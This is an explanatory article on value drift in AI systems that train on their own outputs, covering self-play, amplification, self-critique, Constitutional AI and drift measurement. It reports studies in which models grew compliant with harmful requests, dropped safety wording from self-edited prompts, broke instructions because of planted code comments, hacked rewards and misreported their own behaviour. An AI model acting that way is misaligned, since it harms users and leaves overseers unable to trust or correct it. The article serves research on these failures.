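# Value Drift in AI Systems That Search, Learn and Critique Themselves

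## How search, learning and self-critique form a loop

Value drift is an unintended change in an AI system's tendencies that results from its own repeated learning. The change might be in how readily it takes risks, flatters users or refuses harmful requests. Drift can arise whenever a system generates some of its own training data. Such a system produces several candidate answers or actions, scores them, and learns from the highest-scoring ones. The updated system then produces the next batch. If the scoring is slightly biased, the system can learn that bias, produce new candidates that reflect it, and score them with the same bias again.

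Engineers build these loops partly because expert-written training data is expensive. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds that human feedback may carry too little information once a model approaches human ability. The paper defines self-improvement as a process that runs without ongoing human annotation and in which each round reuses the products of earlier ones. The "self" can include a separate reward model or an answer-checking program, as long as the whole loop runs automatically.

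AI companies have begun to use models to help build the models' successors. Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, *Los Angeles Times*). OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" the same month and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028.

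### AlphaZero's training cycle

The loop is easiest to see in a board game. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that, given only the rules, reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its full training cycle.

It begins with a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a list of probabilities, p, over the possible moves. This is the policy, the part of a system that proposes answers or actions. The network also outputs a single number, v, which estimates how the game will end and serves as a critic, the part that scores.

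The program searches, spending computation on generating and comparing candidate moves, rather than simply playing the move with the highest p. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs simulated continuations from the current position, 800 per move during training. Each step of a simulation favours moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried, that the policy rates as likely, and that have led to positions with a high v. The program then counts how often the simulations took each move from the current position and turns the counts into new probabilities, q. These are usually better than p because they draw on hundreds of simulated continuations, whereas p is only the policy's first estimate.

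AlphaZero picks moves for both sides from q until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ qₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, summed over moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's probabilities q. The third discourages large weights. The second term does the distillation, which means training a model to produce directly what it previously produced only with more computation. After training, the network produces in one pass roughly what used to take 800 simulations, so the next search starts from a better guess and gets further.

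AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself on several thousand specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after about four hours, and lost no games in a 100-game match against it at the end.

In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, a new network began generating training games only if it won more than 55% of its games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped this requirement and continually updates a single network, so each change, good or bad, immediately affects the games that produce the next change.

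This works so well in large part because of z, the game's result. The value estimate can misjudge a position, and search can steer towards those misjudgments, but the rules of chess determine who won, and training cannot change them. The rules serve as an anchor, something outside the loop's control that limits how far it can drift. Most of the loops that raise concerns about values have a weaker anchor.

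### Expert iteration and iterated amplification

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same cycle and gave it its general name, expert iteration. The "expert" is a slow tree search, and the "apprentice" is a fast network. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert finds good moves for them, and a new apprentice learns to imitate those moves. The new apprentice is then used in the search, which makes the expert stronger. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) also treats AlphaZero and expert iteration as one pattern, a "cycle of mutual improvement" between planner and network.

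Their experiments with Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board, show the two halves of the cycle separately. The researchers first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that used 10,000 simulations per move. Without any search of its own, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so distillation had compressed most of the search into a single pass through the network. When they then used the network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one, whereas doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.

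Anthony and colleagues argue that the speed of improvement depends on how much better the expert plays than the apprentice and how much of that gap the apprentice closes in training. They were concerned with playing strength, but the same mechanism can transfer other traits. If the expert's choices are also bolder or more cautious than the apprentice's, for example, the apprentice will pick up some of that difference by imitating them.

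The rules of Hex and chess determine who has won. Paul Christiano wanted a similar cycle for questions where nobody can state in advance what a good answer is, and he compared his approach to AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described the full method, iterated amplification, which other writers call iterated distillation and amplification.

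A person, H, receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of the current model, X, answer those, and H assembles a final answer from the pieces. The team of H and the copies is the amplified system, Amplify(H, X). Next comes distillation, in which X trains to give in one step the answer that the whole team gave. At the start X answers at random and H does all the work. Later X can handle simple questions, so the team can handle slightly harder ones, and X chases a target that keeps moving ahead of it. ("Amplification" has another sense in discussions of drift, where it means that a trait grows from round to round.)

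In expert iteration, the tree search optimises an external objective such as winning. Iterated amplification has no external objective, and what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the person splits questions and combines the results. X therefore learns its goal from the same source as its skill, and there is no game result to correct errors in that source.

The published experiments are not a hard test of this. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The method learned these almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions where ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. This is good evidence that the cycle can be stable without an outside objective when the decompositions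 are right. The paper acknowledges that the experiments leave open whether people can decompose messy real questions. A reader who replied to Christiano's 2017 post thought the distillation step would be the hardest part to make safe.

### The same cycle in language models

For a language model, the search is often just sampling. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, fine-tuning moves the model towards the picked answers, and the process repeats. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) adapts expert iteration to language models in this form and compares several ways of choosing answers. The simplest keeps solutions whose final answer is correct. Another samples complete solutions and keeps the one rated highest by an outcome reward model, a learned scorer of whole solutions. In the most search-like variant, the model builds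 a solution line by line. It proposes several candidates for the next step, a process reward model scores each one, and the solution continues from the highest-scoring candidate, for at most 15 steps.

*ProofOptimizer* (2025) is an especially clear example of this loop. It trains a model to shorten mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The loop starts with 145,000 proofs. For each one, the current model writes four simplifications, the Lean compiler rejects any that fail, and the shortest valid version is kept. A pair of proofs goes into the training set only if the new one is at least 20% shorter, so that the model learns substantial simplifications. The shortened proofs then become the starting material for the next round, so the model shapes its future problems as well as its training data.

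A single notation covers all of these loops. Let πₜ be the policy at round t, Cₜ the critic at round t, and x a prompt or a board position. One round runs as follows:

1. Generate: search with πₜ produces candidates y₁, …, yₖ for each x.
2. Select: Cₜ scores the candidates, and the preferred ones form the selected data, Dₜ.
3. Learn: πₜ₊₁ = Train(πₜ, Dₜ).
4. Update the critic: Cₜ₊₁ may equal Cₜ or differ from it.

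Steps 1 and 2 are separate in plain sampling but interleave in a tree search, because the critic's scores determine which branches the search explores.

| Loop | Candidates | Critic | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Moves tried in 800 simulations | Value estimate v, trained on game results | Positions with the search's move probabilities and the final result |
| Iterated amplification | Answers built from the copies' subanswers | The person's way of splitting and combining | Questions paired with the team's answers |
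| *ProofOptimizer* | Four rewrites of each proof | Lean compiler, then length | Proofs paired with much shorter valid versions |

Training in step 3 can continue from the latest policy, πₜ, or restart each time from the original model, π₀, and fit it to the newest data. *Echo Chamber* (2025) tested restarts with small models on mathematics problems. Accuracy rose less than it did under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy continually, and the models also moved more slowly towards a single dominant style of answer. The paper suggests that repeated restarts help to keep the original spread of outputs. This is only a hypothesis, but it is consistent with how restarts work, because earlier rounds can then influence the model only through the data they leave behind.

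### Where the changes live

A loop can store its gains outside the model's weights as well as in them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and orders some of them by how long a change lasts.

The shortest-lived changes are in the current context, the text the model can read during one task. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one, but it doesn't keep the improvement after the task ends.

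Memory and instructions last longer. Most deployed systems wrap the model in a harness made up of a standing prompt, stored notes, a library of skills and the code that connects the tools. A system can edit all of this without changing the weights, and the edits accumulate indefinitely. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A proposer writes several variants of the current instruction, program or memory. Each variant is compared with the current version on a set of test problems, and a variant that scores better replaces it. In the notation above, the policy at round t is a fixed model plus a changing text, and step 3 replaces the text instead of the weights. Values can shift here as well. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, and in 22 of 54 runs the prompt lost at least one group of value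 words, such as those for honesty or safety, that an earlier version had contained.

Changes to the weights persist into every later use of the model. They are also the hardest changes to inspect, because nobody can read a weight update the way they can read a prompt file and see which sentence was deleted.

Changes also move between these places. AlphaZero uses a temporary search tree to choose a move, and distillation carries the results of the search into the weights. Training a language model on its own revised drafts similarly carries changes from its context into its weights. So a tendency that looks harmless because it disappears at the end of each conversation may persist once someone trains the model on the transcripts.

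### Frozen, shared and co-trained critics

The critic may stay fixed or change along with the policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an example of each. People picked the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model learned to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to increase the predicted reward. In the basic version, the reward model is a frozen critic that stays unchanged after its initial training. In the online version, it is a co-trained critic, because people keep labelling fresh samples and the researchers periodically retrain it.

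A frozen critic applies the same standard throughout, but as the policy changes, the critic may have to score outputs unlike anything in its training data. A co-trained critic can adapt to those outputs, but its standard can change as it retrains. Retraining on fresh human labels pulls the critic back towards human judgment, while retraining on labels derived from the loop's own outputs may not.

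A shared critic is the same model as the policy, used in a different role. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), one model both writes solutions and judges them step by step. It first learns both jobs from selected examples. After that, model n is produced by training model n−1 on its own preferences. These later rounds aim to improve the solutions, but they also change the judge, even if no one intended that, because both roles use the same weights. AlphaZero's policy p and value estimate v also come from one network, but v is trained to match the actual result of each game, a check that self-judging language models often lack.

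Chen and colleagues base their main distinction on this point. They call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator "bounded self-refinement" and reserve "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also modify the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers they surveyed fall into the first category.

### An agent that keeps learning in use

In the rounds described so far, generation, selection and training happen one after another. *My AGI Threat Model* (Steven Byrnes, 2021) describes an agent in which these steps merge. The agent is a guess at how engineers might one day build artificial general intelligence, modelled partly on the human brain and partly on existing game-playing systems.

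The agent has three learned parts. A world model predicts what would happen, a planner proposes plans, and a value function scores them. Programmers write a fourth part, which calculates reward. It might only check whether someone is pressing a button, or whether the answers to some mathematics problems are correct.

All three learned parts keep updating after deployment, which Byrnes considers unavoidable. Suppose the agent hears in conversation that differentiating both sides of an equation can help. The world model has to store the idea, and the value function has to learn by trial and error when the idea is worth using. The value function also has to update for new subgoals. If the agent values a better microscope, and building one requires a smaller laser, the agent has to come to value the smaller laser in its own right.

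The critic in this loop is the learned value function, not the reward signal that the programmers wrote. Reward depends on what actually happens, and when the planner weighs two plans, neither has happened yet, so the value function must score the imagined futures. Byrnes gives the example of putting on shoes to go and buy candy. The person has no candy yet, and so no reward from it, but the learned value of the imagined candy motivates them to go. The value function also covers ideas that a reward calculator cannot register, such as whether the universe is infinite.

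Reward comes after the agent has acted on a plan. In a discussion below the post, Byrnes likened reward to an outside party that "swoops in from time to time and edits the utility function". In round t, the agent uses Cₜ to choose a plan, the world responds, and the reward helps to turn Cₜ into Cₜ₊₁. The agent's goals at any moment therefore depend on the current value function, which Byrnes expects to be unstable by default.

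Readers of the post raised two objections, one of them about definitions. Byrnes had written that the value function would differ from the reward function, and a commenter replied that it is supposed to, because value means expected future reward. For example, someone who is rewarded for being high up and sits at the top of a slide has high reward but low value, because they are about to slide down. Byrnes conceded that the value function should be compared with the expected sum of rewards. This correction doesn't change the architecture, since the value function still determines what the system chooses.

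The same commenter doubted that the field was heading toward learning in deployment, because large models can pick up so much from context after one massive training run. Most language models since then seem to fit that description. Another reader expected steady updates and redeployments to have the same effect as continuous learning in the medium term. If so, Byrnes's agent differs from a language model retrained on its own selected answers mostly in how long each round lasts.

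## What counts as drift, and how it is measured

Whether a round lasts a second or several months, researchers can measure drift in the same way. They choose a trait, such as how often a model accepts a gamble, and write test prompts that the loop never trains on. If s(π) is a policy's mean score on these held-out prompts, the change by round t is:

Δₜ = s(πₜ) − s(π₀)

Drift is the part of Δₜ that the loop's own feedback caused and its designers did not intend.

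Any training can shift a trait, so measuring the loop's effect requires a control run. The control trains for the same time on the same amount of data, but only on answers from the original model, π₀, so later rounds don't learn from earlier ones. If the trait rises by 0.15 in the loop and by 0.05 in the control, feedback accounts for roughly 0.10 of the rise.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use "drift" more broadly in *Value Drifts*, to mean any change in a model's average stance between two points in training, whatever its cause. They asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. This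 large change came from a dataset that people chose, and the model never learned from its own outputs. The distinction matters because a team can replace a bad dataset, but a model that drifts by learning from its own outputs will keep producing bad data.

### A shared shift and scatter between runs

The random seed affects which answers a model samples during training and the order in which it learns from them, so a single run cannot show whether a loop has a general tendency. Suppose researchers run each of two loops four times, changing only the seed between runs, and a risk-taking score starts at 0.50 in every run.

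| | Final scores | Mean change | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop A | 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 | +0.11 | 0.03 |
| Loop B | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

Loop A pushes every run in the same direction. Loop B has no shared direction, but two of its runs moved by 0.30. A company that deploys one model gets the result of one run, which could be one of those two even though Loop B looks stable on average.

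Some scatter is ordinary noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the training seed produced about twice as much variation as the sampling error researchers usually quote, which it puts at ±3.4 percentage points for a 1,000-item benchmark. Scatter points to feedback if it widens faster in the loop than in the control. This seems to have happened in *value dynamics*, a study of small models that learn from answers a judge has picked. In one set of runs that differed only by seed, the trait rose in some and fell in others. The judge's preferences depended on which candidate answers it was shown, and each round of training changed those answers.

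### Collapse, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Collapse is a loss of variety in a model's output. *Break Step* (2026) tracks it with self-BLEU, a measure of how much a model's outputs overlap. When each generation of StableLM-3B reused the same random numbers for sampling, self-BLEU rose from 0.005 to 0.939 in three generations, which means the outputs had become nearly identical. With fresh random numbers, it was 0.010 after four generations.

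A trait can drift while variety and skill remain intact. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models to write without a cue what they would have written with a harmless one, such as "Excellent". Compliance with harmful requests that were not in the training set rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B, averaged over three seeds. Performance on mathematics and instruction following held up. Compliance did not rise when the cue was "Do not help with my request", so repeated training alone did not cause the increase. These figures are peaks, because the team selected the point in training with the highest combined score on two harm benchmarks. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) saw a trait grow while the model's answers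 became less predictable, the opposite of what happens in collapse.

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flawed measure. If a judge overrates long answers, search may pick a padded answer in the first round, before the model has learned anything. Reward hacking becomes drift once the model trains on such answers and starts padding its replies to held-out prompts too. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes an extreme case in which an agent that values fluffy bunnies simulates them instead of looking after real ones. The paper classes this as a change in the agent's effective goals, although the agent still values bunnies and has only found an easier way to satisfy its measure of success.

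Goal misgeneralisation means a system learned the wrong goal in the first place. If every training maze has its exit on the right, an agent may learn to go right instead of learning to find the exit. In a maze with the exit on the left, it fails as badly at round 10 as at round 0, so Δₜ is zero and a drift measurement will miss the problem.

### Why improvement needs an outside standard

A loop is supposed to change the model, so its designers will have wanted some of Δₜ, but Δₜ alone is not enough to tell how much. If a model starts to express doubt more often, that is a success for a team that wanted it to admit uncertainty, but it may be drift for a team that only wanted better mathematics.

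The loop's own critic cannot show whether the policy has drifted, because the two can drift together. Suppose a policy accepts 30% of gambles, its co-trained critic prefers 30%, and over ten rounds both move to 60%. The policy matches the critic's preference in every round, so its scores are as good at the end as at the start. Self-critique also biases a model towards its own output. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tested models that work with images over several turns and found that every open model favoured its own conversations when acting as judge, even after adjusting for ability and leniency. The bias averaged 2.6 points and reached 12.9 for the smallest model.

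Drift has to be measured against something the loop cannot change, such as human labels or a description of the intended behaviour. Designers should settle that description before the loop starts, because otherwise they can relabel any drift as improvement later. A model can become dangerous without drifting in this sense, for example if its designers want it to get better at fraud and it does.

### Hard cases

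A model's self-critique might make it more honest than its designers asked, so that it volunteers flaws in a product it is supposed to sell. This is drift, even if many people would welcome it, because the self-critique caused a change that nobody intended. The designers may decide to keep the change, but they have good reason to record it, since a model strongly drawn to a good value can also override legitimate instructions.

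Coding agents show this pull without any training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 tasks and an instruction that favoured one value, such as efficiency, while comments in the code favoured another, such as security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the efficiency instruction in all ten runs. It drifted little when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency. Anyone who can add comments to the code could exploit this by inventing a security concern.

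If a model rewrites its stated principles but behaves as before, only its stated principles have drifted. Researchers should score stated principles and behaviour as separate traits. The rewritten principles still matter if later rounds read them, as in systems that edit their own instructions, because the new wording may affect behaviour.

An agent may also learn a concept that changes what its old goal refers to. Herd and colleagues call this representation drift, and give the example of a person who values pets and then decides that cows are pets too. They contrast it with motivation drift, in which the preference itself changes, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. A definition based on behaviour covers both, provided that the loop caused the change and nobody intended it. But held-out prompts can detect the change in the pet example only if they mention cows, and prompts written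 before anyone foresaw the new category may mention only cats and dogs.

Herd and colleagues argue that hard-coding the goal would prevent motivation drift but worsen representation drift, because human values survive changes of belief partly by spreading to associated ideas. For example, a Christian who loses their faith may still believe in helping the poor.

### Agents that stray during one long task

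An agent can depart from its instructions during a single task, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The models then received news articles and emails with arguments for the other goal, but no instruction to switch.

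The score is the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share it invested that way in a run under pressure. Shares of 80% and 60% give a score of 0.2. Averaged over 20 seeds, agents with a plain statement of the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More forceful instructions reduced the drift significantly. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting. The team set negative differences to zero before averaging, which biases the scores somewhat upwards because random variation in one direction can no longer cancel variation in the other.

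*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models stayed close to zero drift for 30 steps. It then gave each model the history of a weaker agent, GPT-4o mini, that had already strayed from the goal, to continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version, only GPT-5.1 did. Several other models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

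Inherited goal drift resembles drift in a training loop because a record of past actions influences later ones. But it ends with the session unless the transcripts become training data.

Other changes during long sessions do not seem to build up. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, copied real coding sessions at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, and discarded the copy so the question could not affect the session. A model that claims no preferences in a new chat might name Python as its favourite language when asked partway through a session. On a 0–3 scale of how closely a model keeps to an assistant's usual manner, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after coding-session text than after filler text of the same length. The drop often appeared at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily, and text from unrelated sessions had a comparable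 effect. This looks more like a reaction to the kind of text in the context than feedback from the agent's own choices.

### Comparing with the first or the previous model

Suppose a trait rises by 0.02 per round and the test can only detect changes larger than 0.05. Comparing each model with the one before it will never detect the rise, even though the trait will have moved by 0.40 after 20 rounds. The rise does show up when each model is compared with the starting model. Roe and colleagues make this comparison in their test for amplification and set the threshold above the judge's noise.

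Comparing only the first and last models doesn't show what happened between them. If a trait's score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then returns to 0.5, the total change is zero, even though a company may have deployed a model from the middle of the run, when the score was higher. Comparing models after each round shows when the trait changed and helps identify the cause.

A cumulative score can also hide an agent's recovery. Arike and colleagues add up investments over the whole test, so an early lapse keeps counting against an agent that has corrected itself. Menon and colleagues score the agent's current holdings instead, so the score can return to zero.

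### Scoring statements or behaviour

Asking a model about its values is easy, but the answers are weak evidence of how it behaves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between how verbose models said they were and how many words they produced. For several traits in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), higher self-ratings went with less of the trait in behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). Models also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

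This limits what some drift experiments can establish. *Value dynamics* measures risk-taking by the gambles a model chooses, but it measures insecure coding by the model's answers to three questions about its coding habits. A change in the coding score could mean that the model writes less secure code, or only that it describes its code differently.

Behaviour is better evidence, but one action can have several causes. Saebo and colleagues detected violations by searching the agents' code for fixed patterns. In one condition without hostile comments, the search found more violations over time, but a judge looking for deliberate violations found no increase, so the agents may have been making mistakes. Researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, traced most of an apparent value change during preference training to the model refusing less often. Composite scores are even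 harder to interpret. The Goal Drift Index in *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) can rise because a model has changed its vocabulary or formatting.

### Using a judge that may change

Many drift scores come from a judge model, and a change in the judge can look like a change in the policy. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote specific comments on each one.

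The remedy depends on what has changed. If a new judge is more lenient but keeps the same ranking, researchers can recalibrate its scores. If it ranks the answers differently, they have to rescore the old answers with the new judge. If it gives almost everything the same score, Zhang and Yang recommend not using it.

A fixed set of human-labelled examples can show whether the judge or the system has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge rescore these examples at regular intervals. The examples never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method detected a real change in the judge's version in all 60 test runs and never attributed it to the system. A common alternative tests for a significant difference after every new score. Because each test is another chance for a false positive, this approach gave false alarms on 75% of streams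 in which nothing had changed.

Freezing the judge prevents version changes, but its scores can still become uninformative. In *J-Zero* (2026), a model improved until its fixed judge's scores no longer separated good answers from bad. Li's fixed examples would not reveal this, because the judge would still score them as before. To detect it, people have to label the model's latest answers.

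## Self-critique methods and what a critique can add

The most convenient way to judge a language model's answers is to prompt the same model to critique them. Self-critique needs few or no human labels, and developers can repeat it as often as they like. But in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its own answer didn't give the correct answer to begin with.

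Judging an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute or two, while solving it may take half an hour. The critic may also have information that the policy lacked when it wrote the answer, such as the result of running a program. A critique needs at least one of these advantages to improve answers reliably, and without either, revision can easily make them worse overall.

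### Revising one answer

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) builds the basic loop from three prompts to a single model: one for a draft, one for feedback that names a specific fault and a concrete fix, and one for a revision. The model rereads all its earlier drafts and feedback each time. The loop stops after four passes, or sooner if the draft meets a stopping condition. The model's weights never change.

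The gains from self-critique depended heavily on the task. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, its score rose from 15% to 45%. Spotting missing words afterwards is clearly easier than including every word while writing. In mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, because a faulty solution often reads as smoothly as a correct one. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics exceeded five points.

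*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) carries the critique over from one attempt to the next. An agent tries a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a short note on what went wrong. The agent reads its most recent notes, usually one to three, before trying again. In one household simulation, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up a mug but failed to find the lamp. It wrote that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the next attempt it went there first and succeeded.

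For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests and a computer ran them. Shinn and colleagues removed parts of this system on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, single attempt | 60% |
| Tests and written reflection | 68% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |

Reflection without tests did worse than a single attempt, because the model could not detect when its program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. The same model wrote both the program and the tests, but running the tests produced information that the model did not have when it wrote the program.

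A model's own tests help only if they reliably catch wrong programs. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, and the method raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%.

### When revision makes answers worse

Suppose a model gets a fraction a of its answers right at first. Revision then repairs a fraction f of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of the right ones. The new accuracy is:

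a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Self-critique raises a model's accuracy above its starting value, a, only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where f is the share of wrong answers it repairs and b is the share of right answers it spoils. For a model that is right half the time, the repair rate has to exceed the spoiling rate. For a model that is right 95.5% of the time, the repair rate has to be more than 21 times the spoiling rate, because the model has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair.

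Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve 200 school mathematics problems, then to review its answers and answer again without outside feedback. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two, a net loss of 13 correct answers. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the same kind of problem. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options in these questions often look relevant, so a request to reconsider may lead the model to choose one. The wording of the review prompt changed the size of the loss, but accuracy nearly always ended below that of the first answer.

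Several earlier successes had relied on outside help. In some experiments, including the question-answering tests in *Reflexion*, the system checked each answer against the correct one and stopped once they matched. Because it never revised a correct answer, b was zero and accuracy could not fall. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, but the method has little practical use because it requires already having the correct answers.

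Huang and colleagues also re-examined the sentence-writing task from *Self-Refine*. The useful information in that task had come from the people who wrote the feedback prompt, which explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the researchers put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

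Critique also uses extra computation, which can improve results even without critique. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each other's answers for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, reached 83.0% on the mathematics problems. A majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

These results come from 2023 models that had no special training in self-correction, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model reviews its work. The arithmetic still applies, though, and as first answers improve, a critique must be more accurate to help.

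### Training a model to write critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) had already tried training a model directly to critique. They collected human examples and fine-tuned the model to summarise passages, detect whether a summary had flaws, describe the flaws and revise the summary. The critiques went to human evaluators rather than straight back into training, and the model changed only when the researchers retrained it on new human examples.

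To test whether the critiques helped, writers produced summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Evaluators found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% when they could see eight critiques from the model. They were not just accepting whatever the model wrote, since the writers judged 71% of the assisted evaluators' critiques to be valid, compared with 73% without assistance.

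Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities that people easily confuse:

- Generating (G) is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- Spotting (D, for discrimination) is the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- Explaining (C, for critique) is the quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and the answer with the less serious critique wins. A person decides how serious each critique is, and ignores it if it is invalid.

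If discrimination (D) is higher than generation (G), the model can recognise its better answers. If D is also higher than critique (C), the model can detect flaws that it doesn't put into words. D and C both exceeded G except on tasks the model could not do at all, so judging answers did add something. D exceeded C for summaries and logic puzzles, but C exceeded D for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap between D and C stayed about the same as models grew.

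That gap matters for drift because a model may base its verdict on something nobody would endorse. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a particular labeller's writing style and predict that a summary is flawed because that person's summaries tend to be. The verdict would often be right, but the model's critiques would never mention the style. A loop that trained on such verdicts would select for style as well as quality.

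The paper also cautions that judging work is not always easier than producing it. To evaluate a plan to address climate change, a person might need answers to hard economic questions, which might in turn depend on climate forecasts.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic turned self-critique into a training method. They began with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. To make it harmless without asking people to label harmful answers, they wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", and had models apply them.

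In the supervised phase, the helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle and writes a revision. It critiques and revises four times per prompt, with a new principle each time. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. They leave the critiques out of the training data, so the new model learns to give the revised answer at once.

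The next phase is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model is given a principle and estimates how likely each answer is to be the less harmful one. The team trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. This model, now a frozen critic, scored the policy's answers while reinforcement learning trained the policy to raise its scores.

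This setup gives the critic both new information and an easier task. The policy didn't have the principle when it wrote the first answer, and recognising that an answer helps someone break into a network is easier than writing a good reply to the request. Human raters judged the final model less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm. However, the comparison somewhat favoured the final model, because raters had instructions to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had tended to reward evasion.

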